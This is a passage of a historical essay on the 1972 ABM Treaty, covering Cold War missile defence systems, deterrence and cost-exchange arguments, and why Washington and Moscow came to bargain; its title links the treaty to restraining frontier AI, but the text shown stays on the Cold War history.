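# The 1972 ABM Treaty and the case for restraining frontier AI

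## Missiles, interceptors and retaliation up to the early 1960s

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. An ABM system consists of interceptor missiles, their launchers and the radars that guide them, all meant to destroy warheads in flight. The treaty banned either country from defending its whole territory with such a system but allowed each to defend two small areas, a limit the two governments reduced to one in 1974.

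The ABM Treaty was a surprising bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, and each had enough nuclear weapons to wreck the other. A country that could stop its rival's missiles while its own still got through would have had an enormous advantage. Yet both agreed to forgo most missile defenses and left their cities open to attack. People who want rival states to limit the most capable AI systems now cite the treaty as a precedent. How much the two sides gave up depends on what missiles and interceptors could do.

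### Missiles and the threat of retaliation

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, then coasts on an arc that leaves the atmosphere and comes back down. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) defines an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as one with a range of about 3,000 to 8,000 nautical miles, or roughly 5,500 to 15,000 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile works similarly but is fired from under the sea. The rocket falls away early, and the warhead arrives over the target inside a small heat-resistant shell, the reentry vehicle, at about 24,000 kilometres an hour.

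In 1960 neither side had a working defence against such warheads, so each relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a punishment that outweighs any gain from attacking. On this reasoning, a Soviet leader who could destroy Washington would hold back because American weapons would then destroy Moscow.

The threat works only if some of the weapons behind it survive. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. In November 1957 a panel advising President Dwight Eisenhower gave the highest priority to protecting against one such attack, in which Soviet missiles would hit American airfields while the bombers were on the ground. The weapons that could survive a first strike and hit back make up a retaliatory force, also called a second-strike capability. The submarine USS *George Washington*, which went on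 patrol in November 1960 with sixteen Polaris missiles, was part of such a force because an attacker had little hope of finding it.

Two countries are mutually vulnerable when neither can protect itself from the other's retaliation. If both have missile submarines at sea and no interceptors around their cities, they are mutually vulnerable whether or not they want to be.

Strategists also distinguish two kinds of stability between rivals. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely. It is poor if both sides' bombers stand on open runways, because a general who expects war then has reason to attack before his are destroyed. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressed to build more weapons because of what the other builds. A government whose submarines would survive any attack can leave its own forces unchanged when its rival adds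 a hundred land-based missiles.

### Nike Zeus and the decoy problem

In March 1955 the US Army began looking for a way to shoot down warheads by commissioning a study from Bell Telephone Laboratories, and two years later it started developing a system called Nike Zeus. Air defences in the Second World War did well enough if they shot down 10 to 15 per cent of the attacking aircraft, but Bell's engineers assumed that they would need to stop 95 to 100 per cent of nuclear missiles, according to the Missile Defense Agency's official history, *Nike Zeus* (2009). They chose to intercept missiles near the end of their flight because they would have too little information about a launch to aim earlier, and they planned to arm the interceptor with a nuclear warhead.

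Zeus needed four kinds of radar. An acquisition radar scanned the whole sky and picked up incoming objects far out in space. A discrimination radar was meant to distinguish the warhead from the objects travelling with it. A target-tracking radar followed the warhead and fed its position to a computer, which calculated a meeting point and launched the interceptor. A missile-tracking radar then followed the interceptor and sent it steering orders until it reached that point and exploded. Because there would be only 10 to 15 minutes of warning, most of this had to run automatically, and a human operator could only veto a launch.

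The official history lists thirteen tests between June 1962 and November 1963 in which the Army fired Zeus interceptors at real ICBMs near Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. Nine succeeded, three partly succeeded and one failed.

Jerome Wiesner, President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, later explained why decoys were a problem for Zeus. Above the atmosphere, a lightweight decoy travels as fast as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. An attacker could therefore swamp the defence by sending cheap decoys along with the real warheads. The defenders could wait until the whole group entered the atmosphere, where the air would slow the decoys and the warheads would pull ahead. But Zeus could not react fast enough to wait that long, and it could not handle enough targets at once. Nor could anyone be sure that a nuclear explosion at such a low altitude would not damage the defence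 itself.

The explosions also caused what engineers called blackout. A nuclear blast strips electrons from air molecules, and for a while radar waves cannot pass through the gas. Zeus's own interceptors could black out its radar, or the attacker could deliberately set off a warhead early and send others in behind it. Each interceptor could also deal with only a few targets, because it killed with neutrons, which have a short effective range. They penetrate a nearby warhead and heat it until it melts.

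Wiesner did not think cost was the most important objection, although early Army studies estimated that 60 batteries of 50 interceptors each would cost about $10 billion in total, and 120 batteries about $15 billion. There was plenty of pressure to spend the money, including full-page magazine advertisements that listed the industrial towns in line for contracts. By Wiesner's account, Kennedy spent hundreds of hours collecting scientists' views on the system.

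In January 1963 the Kennedy administration announced that it would move on from Zeus to a successor, Nike-X. This had radars that could track many objects at once and a second, low-altitude interceptor, Sprint, which could wait until the atmosphere had separated the warheads from the decoys. That April Senator Strom Thurmond tried to have Zeus deployed as a stopgap, but the Senate rejected his proposal after debating it in its first closed session in twenty years.

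Better radars eased the decoy problem without solving it. The military analyst Mikhail Khodarenok, in a Carnegie Endowment volume on missile defence (2013), writes that a single missile confronts a modern defence with a cloud some 300 kilometres long and 100 across, containing about ten warheads and heavy decoys, a few dozen light decoys and hundreds of thousands of pieces of radar-reflecting chaff. Intercepting lower down makes it easier to tell warheads from decoys, he writes, but shrinks the area each interceptor can protect. Low interception therefore suits a missile silo or a bunker far better than a city.

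### System A and the defence of Moscow

Soviet engineers faced the same obstacles. In the early 1950s a group of marshals warned the Communist Party's Central Committee that the air defences then being built would be useless against ballistic missiles. In 1956 the government approved an experimental system, System A, at a new test range beside Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan, with Grigory Kisunko as chief designer.

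On 4 March 1961 the Soviet Union used a V-1000 interceptor to destroy the warhead of one of its own R-12 intermediate-range missiles. Gruntman (2018), in *The Man Who Shot Down a Long-Range Ballistic Missile*, counts this as the first interception and destruction of a long-range missile's warhead; the US Army had earlier hit shorter-range missiles. The V-1000 did it without a nuclear explosion. According to the defence website Air Power Australia, it carried 16,000 tungsten-carbide balls packed in TNT, which burst into a disc of fragments on a command from the ground.

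Kisunko's bureau drew on this work for the A-35, a system to protect Moscow. Pavel Podvig reports in the Carnegie Endowment volume that the first design was meant to stop up to eighteen reentry vehicles, using three precision radars and up to eight interceptors for each. Officials at the Ministry of Defence complained in 1959 and 1960 that it was too complicated and would achieve too little.

By early 1965 the designers had a revised plan with sixteen launch complexes. Each complex had eight interceptors, one radar to follow the target and two to follow the interceptors. Each was meant to destroy one missile, so the full system could deal with sixteen. The interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, carried a nuclear warhead of several megatons, so the A-35 still had the blackout problem. The system also left some directions of attack uncovered, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists'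 *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*.

The Soviet Union also worked on a more ambitious system, Taran. Vladimir Chelomey, a missile designer, proposed it in 1962 as a way to defend most of the country, using ICBMs as interceptors. Work stopped in October 1964 after a change in the Soviet leadership.

Meanwhile the attack was growing much faster than the defence. Podvig estimates that the United States had about 70 ballistic missiles able to reach Soviet territory at the end of 1960, including some that were not intercontinental but were based within range. An A-35 that could stop eighteen warheads would have mattered against a force of that size. By the end of 1962 the United States had about 200 ICBMs, according to squadron records compiled by Norris and Cochran. By the end of 1965 it had 800 of the new Minuteman I missiles on land and some 380 missiles on submarines,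 while the system planned around Moscow was meant to stop sixteen.

The Soviet Union started well behind the United States but caught up in the second half of the 1960s. An American intelligence estimate, since published by the State Department, put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 working ICBM launchers on 1 October 1963. According to the government account reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States stopped adding missiles in 1967, at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles, while the Soviet Union had around 1,000 ICBMs when arms talks opened in November 1969 and around 1,500 when they ended in 1972. Soviet warheads at sea rose from about 70 in 1963 to about 200 in 1969. All the Soviet figures are estimates, since Moscow published almost nothing about its forces.

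The United States and the Soviet Union were approaching strategic parity, a rough equality of long-range nuclear forces, though the equality was very rough. The United States still led in bombers. It also led in warheads because it was starting to fit its missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. The Soviet Union had the heavier missiles.

### Arms control between enemies

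While engineers worked on interceptors, a small group of American academics was rethinking what rival states could usefully agree about. The older idea was disarmament, which meant reducing weapons and eventually eliminating them. Its critics thought this goal was utopian, and also beside the point if a smaller arsenal made war more tempting.

Thomas Schelling, an economist then at Harvard, set out the alternative in a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which *Daedalus* reprinted in 2005. He started from the premise that both countries would lose in a nuclear war, so a gain for one was not automatically a loss for the other. An advantage in striking first makes war more likely even when both sides have it, because each knows that the other is tempted too. Each might therefore benefit from giving up some of its capacity for surprise attack if the other did the same.

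Schelling argued that weapons that could devastate cities but could not hit the enemy's missiles were safer, because they gave neither side a reason to strike first. He compared two retaliatory forces facing each other to an exchange of hostages. In his view, the right agreement might call for fewer weapons, different ones or even more. It would not depend on good faith, since each side would keep to a limit because it expected the other to drop the limit if it cheated. Schelling pointed out that both countries had already stopped testing nuclear weapons on that basis, with no signed document and no inspections.

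He acknowledged the difficulties. Deciding whether a given weapon makes war more or less likely takes technical analysis, experts will disagree, and the answer can go out of date within a year. For example, a satellite that seems to provide reassuring warning may turn out to be good at finding targets. Measures small enough to analyse properly may also be so small that they plainly favour one side. He thought unwritten understandings would hold better if they relied on simple lines, such as no tests at all, than on finely drawn ones.

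In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin, another of the field's founders, gave arms control its standard definition in *Strategy and Arms Control*. The arms control historian Michael Krepon quotes it in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They called arms control an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy", based on the interests enemies share in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Henry Kissinger, later Nixon's national security adviser, wrote at about the same time that arms control should keep retaliatory forces in equilibrium, and that both sides should try to make theirs invulnerable.

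None of this settled what to do about ABM systems. In his 1960 essay, Schelling suggested that defences around missile sites might help by making a retaliatory force harder to destroy. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the field's founding books in 1961, disagreed with his colleagues when they turned strongly against missile defence.

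## The argument that defending cities makes war more likely, 1961–1968

Brennan's colleagues turned against missile defence because they concluded that interceptors around cities would make nuclear war more likely. Their argument has four steps:

1. No defence can stop a full nuclear attack.
2. An imperfect defence works far better against the few missiles that survive a first strike than against an entire force, so it rewards the country that strikes first.
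3. The other country can cancel the defence by adding warheads, and pays less for them than the defence cost.
4. Both countries are therefore safer if neither builds a defence, and a country that accepts a mutual ban gives up nothing of value.

American officials came to accept this argument gradually. When the Army proposed in 1961 to put Nike Zeus around 27 cities, the Kennedy administration funded further development but refused to deploy it. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* attributed the refusal to the system's limited effectiveness. By the end of 1966, Robert McNamara was arguing that even a system that worked as well as its engineers hoped would be a mistake.

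### Why stopping nine warheads in ten is not enough

Wiesner and York brought the technical case to the public in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a 1964 article in *Scientific American*. By then Wiesner had left the White House for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Herbert York had been the Pentagon's chief scientist under Eisenhower and Kennedy. Both had access to classified information and assured readers that none of it would change their argument.

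They began with the Battle of Britain, which the British won by shooting down about one German bomber in ten on each raid. The average bomber therefore lasted only about ten raids, too few to do crippling damage. A defence against nuclear missiles has to stop a far larger share. An attacker could easily own ten missiles for every important target, and one warhead is enough to destroy most targets, so the attack succeeds even if the defence stops nine of the ten.

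The attacker also has the advantage of choosing when to strike, while the defenders must stay ready for years to fire within minutes. It can concentrate its missiles on a few cities, or attack the defence itself, and once one warhead gets through, "the rest have a free ride". It can also avoid the interceptors by exploding warheads on the ground upwind of a city, so that radioactive fallout drifts over the people in the defended area.

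Defenders also start late, because engineers cannot design a defence until they know something about the weapons it has to stop. Wiesner and York's example was SAGE, a network of radars, computers, aircraft and missiles that the United States began in the early 1950s to stop Soviet bombers. Ten years later it might have coped quite well with a 1950s attack, but by then the Soviet Union also had missiles, and a few of them could destroy SAGE's vital centres and clear the way for the bombers. Nike Zeus would have had the same problem, because it would have been fully deployed only at the end of the 1960s, with a design meant to stop missiles from the start of the decade. Wiesner and York added that research on defences had proved the best way to invent the decoys and other devices that defeat them.

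*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, estimated that the Zeus deployment the Army wanted in 1959 would have cost $13–14 billion, and that the Army would have had to tear most of it out almost before it was operational to make room for Nike-X. Nike-X had problems too. Its short-range interceptor, Sprint, had succeeded completely in one of six tests. Its long-range interceptor, Spartan, which was meant to give some cover to the whole country from about a dozen sites, was still being designed. Nobody knew whether programmers could write software in advance for every situation that might arise in a large attack.

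The nine-in-ten argument depends on the size of the attack. An enemy with 25 missiles and few decoys does not have enough to send ten at each target, and supporters of defence quickly used this in their arguments.

### How a leaky defence rewards a first strike

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece. Whichever attacks first destroys 80 per cent of the other's missiles in their silos, leaving 200 to fire back. A then builds interceptors around its cities that can stop 150 warheads.

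| What happens | Warheads fired at A | Stopped | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 850 |
| A attacks first and B retaliates | 200 | 150 (75%) | 50 |

Before A built its interceptors, its leaders could expect 1,000 warheads to land if B struck first and 200 if A did, and 200 would have wrecked the country. The interceptors cut those numbers to 850 and 50. Fifty would still be the worst disaster in A's history, so its leaders have no reason to attack on an ordinary day. But if they believe in a crisis that war is coming anyway, they can wait and risk 850 warheads or strike now and face 50. B's leaders know that if they wait, only 50 of their warheads may arrive, so they too have a reason to fire early. The interceptors have therefore worsened crisis stability, even though they can't hurt anyone.

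Wiesner and York discussed the extreme version, a defence "truly airtight and in the exclusive possession of one of the powers", which would leave the other open to an attack that it could not answer. They thought that if one government built even fallout shelters on a massive scale, the other's military planners would have to consider that it might be preparing to strike first. The physicist Edward Teller, a supporter of missile defence who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, also told a Senate subcommittee that an effective defence could upset the strategic balance, according to *Time*'s *Defense: The Atomic Arsenal*. But he concluded that the United States should not sign a test ban that got in the way of developing one.

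The example overstates the danger in the 1960s because it assumes that a first strike could destroy 80 per cent of the victim's missiles. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), given in San Francisco that September, McNamara said that the Soviet Union had no such ability and could not acquire one in the foreseeable future. He listed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in protected silos and 656 missiles on submarines, most of which were hidden at sea at any given time. A defence able to stop 150 warheads would have made little difference against a retaliatory force of that size.

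B can also restore its position by putting 150 more warheads on submarines, where A's first strike cannot reach them. Then 350 survive, A stops 150, and 200 arrive, the same number as before A built its defence. Or B can put three warheads on each of its missiles. The 200 surviving missiles then carry 600 warheads, and 450 get past the interceptors, which leaves A in more danger than before it paid for a defence.

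But A can also put three warheads on each of its 1,000 missiles, giving it 3,000 warheads. If each has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, aiming two at every silo would use only two-thirds of A's missiles and leave B with about 4 per cent of its own, or 40. Those 40 carry 120 warheads, fewer than A's interceptors can stop. Adding warheads to beat a defence therefore also makes a first strike much more effective, whereas adding submarines does not.

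### The cost of cancelling a defence

Whether B would add warheads to offset the defence depends partly on cost. The cost-exchange ratio compares the cost of adding defence with the attacker's cost of cancelling it. If a dollar of warheads cancels four dollars of interceptors, the defender will lose any arms race that both sides are determined to continue.

McNamara and his deputy, Cyrus Vance, worked through the sums for President Lyndon Johnson in the 1966 memorandum. They compared two versions of Nike-X, each with Spartan interceptors covering the whole country. Posture A, which was essentially what the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted, added Sprint interceptors around 25 cities and would cost $9.9 billion. Posture B defended 50 cities more heavily, for $19.4 billion. McNamara warned that past experience suggested the real cost would be 50 to 100 per cent higher. He then estimated how many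 Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976, in millions:

| | Soviet Union strikes first, no Soviet build-up | United States strikes first, no Soviet build-up | Soviet Union strikes first, after a Soviet build-up | United States strikes first, after a Soviet build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Nike-X | 100 | 80 | – | – |
| Posture A | 15 | 15 | 90 | 75 |
| Posture B | 10 | 5 | 75 | 70 |

If the Soviet Union did not build up its forces, the defence would save 85 or 90 million lives in a war that the Soviet Union started. But McNamara thought that Soviet planners would pay more attention to a war that the United States started. In such a war, Posture B would cut American deaths from 80 million to 5 million, and a country that expected to lose 5 million people might not be deterred. So the Soviet Union would add missiles, perhaps 200 mobile ones against Posture A or 650 against Posture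 B, and most of the saving in lives would disappear.

The claim that a rival will cancel out a defence rests on a belief about Soviet aims. McNamara wanted the United States to have an "assured-destruction capability", a retaliatory force large enough to destroy the attacker as a functioning society. In a 1967 speech he said that 400 weapons of about a megaton each would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. He believed that Soviet leaders wanted the same ability and would pay to keep it.

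It was less clear how much the Soviet Union would have to spend. McNamara's ratios depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten in order to deter an attack. If 22 million was enough, they could offset four dollars of American spending with one dollar of their own. At 44 million they would have to match the United States dollar for dollar, and at 66 million they would have to spend $1.67 for every American dollar. The build-up in the table raises American deaths to 70 million or more, which is above the most expensive of these levels. McNamara's conclusion could still hold, because it rested on Soviet determination to respond as well as on cost. But his own figures did not support the claim that offence was always cheaper than defence.

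Even after the Soviet response, Posture B would reduce American deaths in a war that the Soviet Union started from 100 million to 75 million. McNamara wrote that a defence would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense", despite the 25 million lives saved. He may have had little faith in a difference of that size. He noted that the results were highly sensitive to small changes in the forces and the pattern of attack, left out deaths from firestorms and disease, and assumed that both sides' interceptors would work well.

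McNamara therefore advised Johnson not to defend cities against a Soviet attack and to seek a formal or informal agreement with Moscow to limit ABM systems. He reasoned that the United States would give up only a defence that the Soviet Union would offset anyway, and that both countries would save money. That holds if the offset is nearly complete. If it is not, each country gives up some real protection in return for a lower risk of war, which may still be a good trade. According to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021), neither government wanted to be in an inferior position and both sought an advantage, so safety was not their only concern.

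### Action and reaction

McNamara told his San Francisco audience that the United States had held back from building a large ABM system because of the "action-reaction phenomenon". If it built one, the Soviet Union would be "strongly motivated" to add enough offensive weapons to cancel the benefit, according to the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*.

The best evidence for the claim was that the United States was already improving its missiles, mainly as a hedge against defences that the Soviet Union had not yet built and might never build. The Soviet Union was building the system around Moscow, which American intelligence expected to have 96 to 128 launchers, and what the Americans called the Tallinn system across its north-western approaches. American analysts disagreed about whether Tallinn was meant to stop missiles or high-flying bombers, but McNamara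 planned on the assumption that the Soviet Union would have some kind of ABM system around its major cities by the early 1970s. The Pentagon had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on ways to get through such a defence. It was also speeding up Poseidon, a new submarine missile, and preparing to put three separately aimed warheads on Minuteman III.

Critics interpreted the same years differently. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), written at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that worked for the Pentagon, collected arguments for and against McNamara's approach. It quoted the analyst R. Gastil, who pointed out that France tried several times in the nineteenth century to catch up with the British navy and gave up each time Britain built more ships. This suggests that a rival stops competing when it sees no hope of winning. Gastil suspected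 that falling American budgets for strategic weapons in the mid-1960s had encouraged the Soviet Union to try harder.

The timing gives him some support. The Soviet Union kept adding ICBMs after the United States stopped in 1967, even though the United States did not yet have a working ABM site. American defences were therefore not the only thing that could make Moscow build missiles. The timing does not show how many more it would have built if the United States had put Nike-X around 50 cities.

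### Defending missile silos

Interceptors around missile silos give an attacker less to gain. In the example, suppose that B uses interceptors to protect its silos and stops 150 of A's 1,000 warheads. The other 850, at the same success rate, destroy 680 missiles instead of 800, which leaves B with 320 to fire back instead of 200. The 150 interceptions increase B's retaliation by 60 per cent, whereas the same number of interceptions cut it by three-quarters when they protected A's cities.

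Silos are also easier to defend than cities, which need almost perfect protection. A missile force only needs enough surviving missiles to retaliate, silos can withstand a near miss, and the defenders know where each attacking warhead is heading. Wiesner and York called defending a silo by far the simplest case for Nike Zeus, but they thought that hiding missiles, moving them or building more would protect a retaliatory force more reliably.

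McNamara estimated that even if the Soviet Union fired all its accurate ICBMs at the Minuteman silos in mid-1974, about 470 missiles would survive. A light version of Nike-X would raise that to 730. If the Soviet Union put six accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles, 90 would survive without a defence and 280 with one. Protecting silos would add about $660 million to the cost of a light system. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a similar case for defending missiles in his 1969 essay *The Case for Strategic Force Defense*, which appears in a Strategic Studies Institute collection.

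But a rival may not be able to tell the two kinds of defence apart. McNamara's light system would also have reduced American deaths in 1974 from 100 million to 85 million if the Soviet Union struck first, or from 80 million to 65 million if the United States did. A Soviet planner who saw the radars going up had no guarantee that Washington would stop at a light system. The government presented that system mainly as a defence of cities against China, but *A Case For Missile Defense* (1969), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that it would be rather better at defending missiles.

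### Brennan's objection

Donald Brennan disagreed with his colleagues and wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to build massive defences of their populations rather than add more offensive weapons. "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians," he wrote in 1969, as quoted in The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense*. Schelling had described two retaliatory forces as an exchange of hostages, and Brennan objected to such an exchange. In *For the ABM* (1969), he complained that American plans would protect missiles that held other people hostage, when a defence ought to save lives. He also favoured talks with the Soviet Union.

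His proposal shows that the case against defence assumes B is free to add warheads, which it would need to do to cancel A's interceptors. If the two governments can agree to limit interceptors, perhaps they can agree to limit missiles instead, and then the defences would keep their value. McNamara's table does not rule this out, because it assumes that the Soviet Union builds more missiles.

But limiting missiles does not remove the advantage of striking first. If an agreement holds B to 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, A can still destroy 800 of them and intercept 150 of the other 200, and B is no longer allowed to build more to compensate. Brennan's plan would need missiles that survive a first strike, or defences good enough to blunt the first strike as well as the reply. In the 1980s, people again debated whether a near-perfect defence would be safer.

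Other supporters of defence argued that mutual vulnerability was a weak deterrent. The United States had promised to protect its allies, and Gastil asked whether it would fight for Berlin or West Germany if 100 million people would die on each side. With better offensive and defensive forces the toll might be 20 to 40 million, and he thought Soviet leaders would then take the promise more seriously. McNamara saw this as part of the problem, because a Soviet leader who believed that the United States would find a nuclear war more bearable would have good reason to build more missiles.

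The Joint Chiefs also wanted Nike-X. They met Johnson in Austin, Texas, on 6 December 1966, and the State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966) list the ABM system among five major issues on which they and McNamara still disagreed. They told the president that the system might save 30 to 50 million lives, make a Soviet attack harder to plan and preserve a nuclear balance that favoured the United States. They also argued that a defence would show that the United States was not thinking of striking first, whereas McNamara expected Moscow to draw the opposite conclusion. The White House memorandum *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* lists Wiesner and York among the advisers Johnson called in a month later to discuss the question.

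Much of this disagreement was about how likely war was and how far defences would change that, neither of which anyone could measure. In McNamara's figures for a Soviet first strike after a Soviet build-up, Posture B reduces deaths from 100 million to 75 million, so on average it saves lives unless it raises the chance of war by more than a third. If the Soviet Union did not respond, deaths would fall to 10 million, and war would have to become more than ten times as likely before the defence did more harm than good. Brennan thought war could easily happen and the world had been lucky so far, so he cared most about survival. His opponents thought deterrence was working and did not want to disturb it.

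The dispute also changed people's positions on nuclear deterrence. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, noticed in *The Politics of ABM* (1969) that people who had long believed in deterrence were now attacking it to defend the ABM system, while their opponents, many of them on the left and once sceptical of deterrence, now firmly supported it.

### Accidental launches and China

The case against defending cities is weakest when the attack is small. Deterrence cannot prevent an accidental launch, because nobody has decided to attack. A small system of interceptors might stop one or a few missiles, and it would barely weaken the other side's retaliation. If A could stop only ten warheads, 190 of B's surviving 200 would still arrive.

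McNamara accepted that a light Nike-X system, at about $4 billion, would protect the country very well against accidents and almost eliminate nuclear blackmail, meaning threats to fire one or a few missiles. He did not think either danger alone justified the money. He also doubted the system would stay light. He expected people in Tampa or Sacramento to ask why their taxes were protecting New York. A defence of cities against the Soviet Union, once begun, would in his view cost about $40 billion over ten years. In San Francisco he warned of a "mad momentum" in the development of new weapons, according to *Time*'s *Defense: The Missing Card*.

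China was a harder problem for McNamara. In October 1966 it fired a nuclear-armed missile with a range of about 400 miles, and American intelligence saw signs that it was preparing to test a much larger rocket. McNamara estimated that 25 Chinese ICBMs could kill 5 million Americans and that 75 could kill 10 million. With a light defence, he estimated, those figures would fall to zero and 1 million. His reason for rejecting a defence against the Soviet Union did not apply to China, which would have too few missiles to overwhelm the interceptors and could not quickly build more. He wrote in his memorandum that China was unlikely to have a significant number of ICBMs before the mid-1970s, so a crash programme was unnecessary, but he recommended starting work on a light system. In his San Francisco speech he argued against a heavy system but announced a light one, later named Sentinel.

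The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin challenged that exception in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that an attacker could defeat the light system, and every other design then being considered, with cheap decoys, similar devices and suitable tactics. If they were right, a small force could get through even if the country that built it was not rich, and McNamara's low estimates of deaths from a Chinese attack were too optimistic. McNamara had conceded in his own memorandum that telling warheads from decoys would "always remain an unresolved issue".

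## Why both governments became willing to bargain, 1966–1970

McNamara's advice to seek a limit on ABM systems was useful only if Soviet leaders also saw them as a problem, and in early 1967 they did not seem to. Three years later, Soviet negotiators were willing to confine missile defence to Moscow and Washington, and the American government was struggling to pay for its own system.

### Kosygin in London and at Glassboro

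Johnson called for a mutual halt to ABM work in his State of the Union address in January 1967. On 21 January he wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to propose talks that would "curb the strategic arms race", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Kosygin had not yet replied when reporters in London asked him about a moratorium on 9 February. He avoided a direct answer, but said that defensive systems do not cause arms races and are "a factor preventing the annihilation of people". Six days later the party newspaper *Pravda* published a softer version, in which Kosygin said his government was ready to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons. *Russians Agree to Missile Talks* (Anderson, 1967) treated that as the first hint that Moscow would negotiate.

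Kosygin was blunter in private. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes on the British record of Kosygin's talk with Prime Minister Harold Wilson and Foreign Secretary George Brown. Kosygin told them that any child knew offensive weapons were easier to buy than defensive ones, but that he was astounded by a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He argued that nuclear war would lose its point and mankind could live in peace if every country perfected its missile defences, whereas scrapping them would shift the money into offensive weapons. Brennan made a similar moral case in the United States.

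But Kosygin also told Wilson and Brown in February 1967 that he "fully understood" the view that one side's defences push the other to build more offensive weapons. So he already knew the main American argument, though he rejected it. He said that he did not want to develop ABM systems, because they were very costly, and that his government had taken no final decision. On 27 February he replied to Johnson that he was prepared to continue exchanging views, but he set no date.

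Johnson and Kosygin met on 23 and 25 June at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey, while Kosygin was in the United States for a United Nations session. Johnson wanted to set a time and place for talks. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarises Kosygin's reply that offensive weapons, developed "beyond reason", were the real cause of tension. Over lunch on the first day, McNamara argued for limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans were willing to consider the whole arms race together. But he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and he accused the Americans of a commercial approach.

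Johnson told Kosygin that afternoon that the American proposal covered offensive weapons too. Two days later Kosygin complained again that it covered only defences, and Johnson corrected him again. Kosygin then said he would come back with a team of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but that he saw little chance of progress while the war in Vietnam continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. He asked how the United States could cut its military budget while spending over $20 billion on Vietnam, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the second day's lunch.

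The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later partly blamed the setting. He told his American counterpart, Llewellyn Thompson, that Johnson should have let McNamara speak to Kosygin alone, because the large audience had inhibited him. The lunch also ended before McNamara had finished. A National Security Archive photo caption describes Kosygin at the occasion as bemused. According to Thompson's August 1967 letter (National Security Archive, 1967), Dobrynin also complained that a diplomat could not easily hold his own against opponents who raised technical points. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military, and concluded that the Soviet government had been debating the question at length.

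Moscow had good reason to doubt Thompson's assurance to Dobrynin that the United States was "not trying to freeze an advantage". The United States had just stopped adding missiles and the Soviet Union was still catching up, so a freeze on all long-range weapons in the summer of 1967 would have preserved the American lead. A ban on defences alone would have been little better for Moscow, because it would have left the larger American force able to reach every Soviet city.

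### Why the Soviet position changed

The Soviet government agreed to talks in 1968. According to a State Department overview, the two sides were about to announce them in August, along with a summit, when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reports that the Soviet position had moved considerably by then, and that the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, expressed concern that ABM systems were destabilising. In spring 1970, when the Americans proposed allowing each side to defend only its capital, his delegation showed interest, and in August it firmly endorsed the idea.

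Disappointment with the A-35 partly explains the Soviet willingness to bargain. In 1967 a Ministry of Defence commission decided against building the whole system, partly because it could not cope with missiles that carried several warheads. The Soviet Union eventually finished only four of the eight planned launch sites, with 64 interceptors in total. CIA analysts noticed the cuts and wrote in August 1970 that Soviet planners had probably recognised that a determined attacker could saturate the system or exhaust its interceptors. Limiting missile defences to the two capitals would therefore require Moscow to give up very little, since it could keep the one system it was building.

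Money was also a reason to bargain. At Glassboro, Kosygin told Johnson that he had to present a three-year budget when he got home and that people kept asking him for more money for civilian projects. An American briefing for NATO, *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), suggested that the Soviets could keep annual costs down by building more slowly or building less. It also suggested that they should be sensitive to warnings of a new arms race, because their boasts about missiles had already provoked an American build-up that left the Soviets worse off.

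Moscow could have stopped building the A-35 on its own, so the system's problems do not explain why it wanted a treaty. A treaty would also stop the United States, which had better radars, fast low-altitude interceptors and a plan to cover the whole country. In *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, the Army historian Lang (2017) reports that Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of defence, said in 1972 that the Russians had worried most about defensive systems during the talks while the Americans concentrated on offensive ones. In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) gives several Soviet motives for an agreement, including a belief that the Americans were well ahead in technology, the arrival of MIRVs, the wish to lock in parity, better relations with the West, and savings that could go to the civilian economy.

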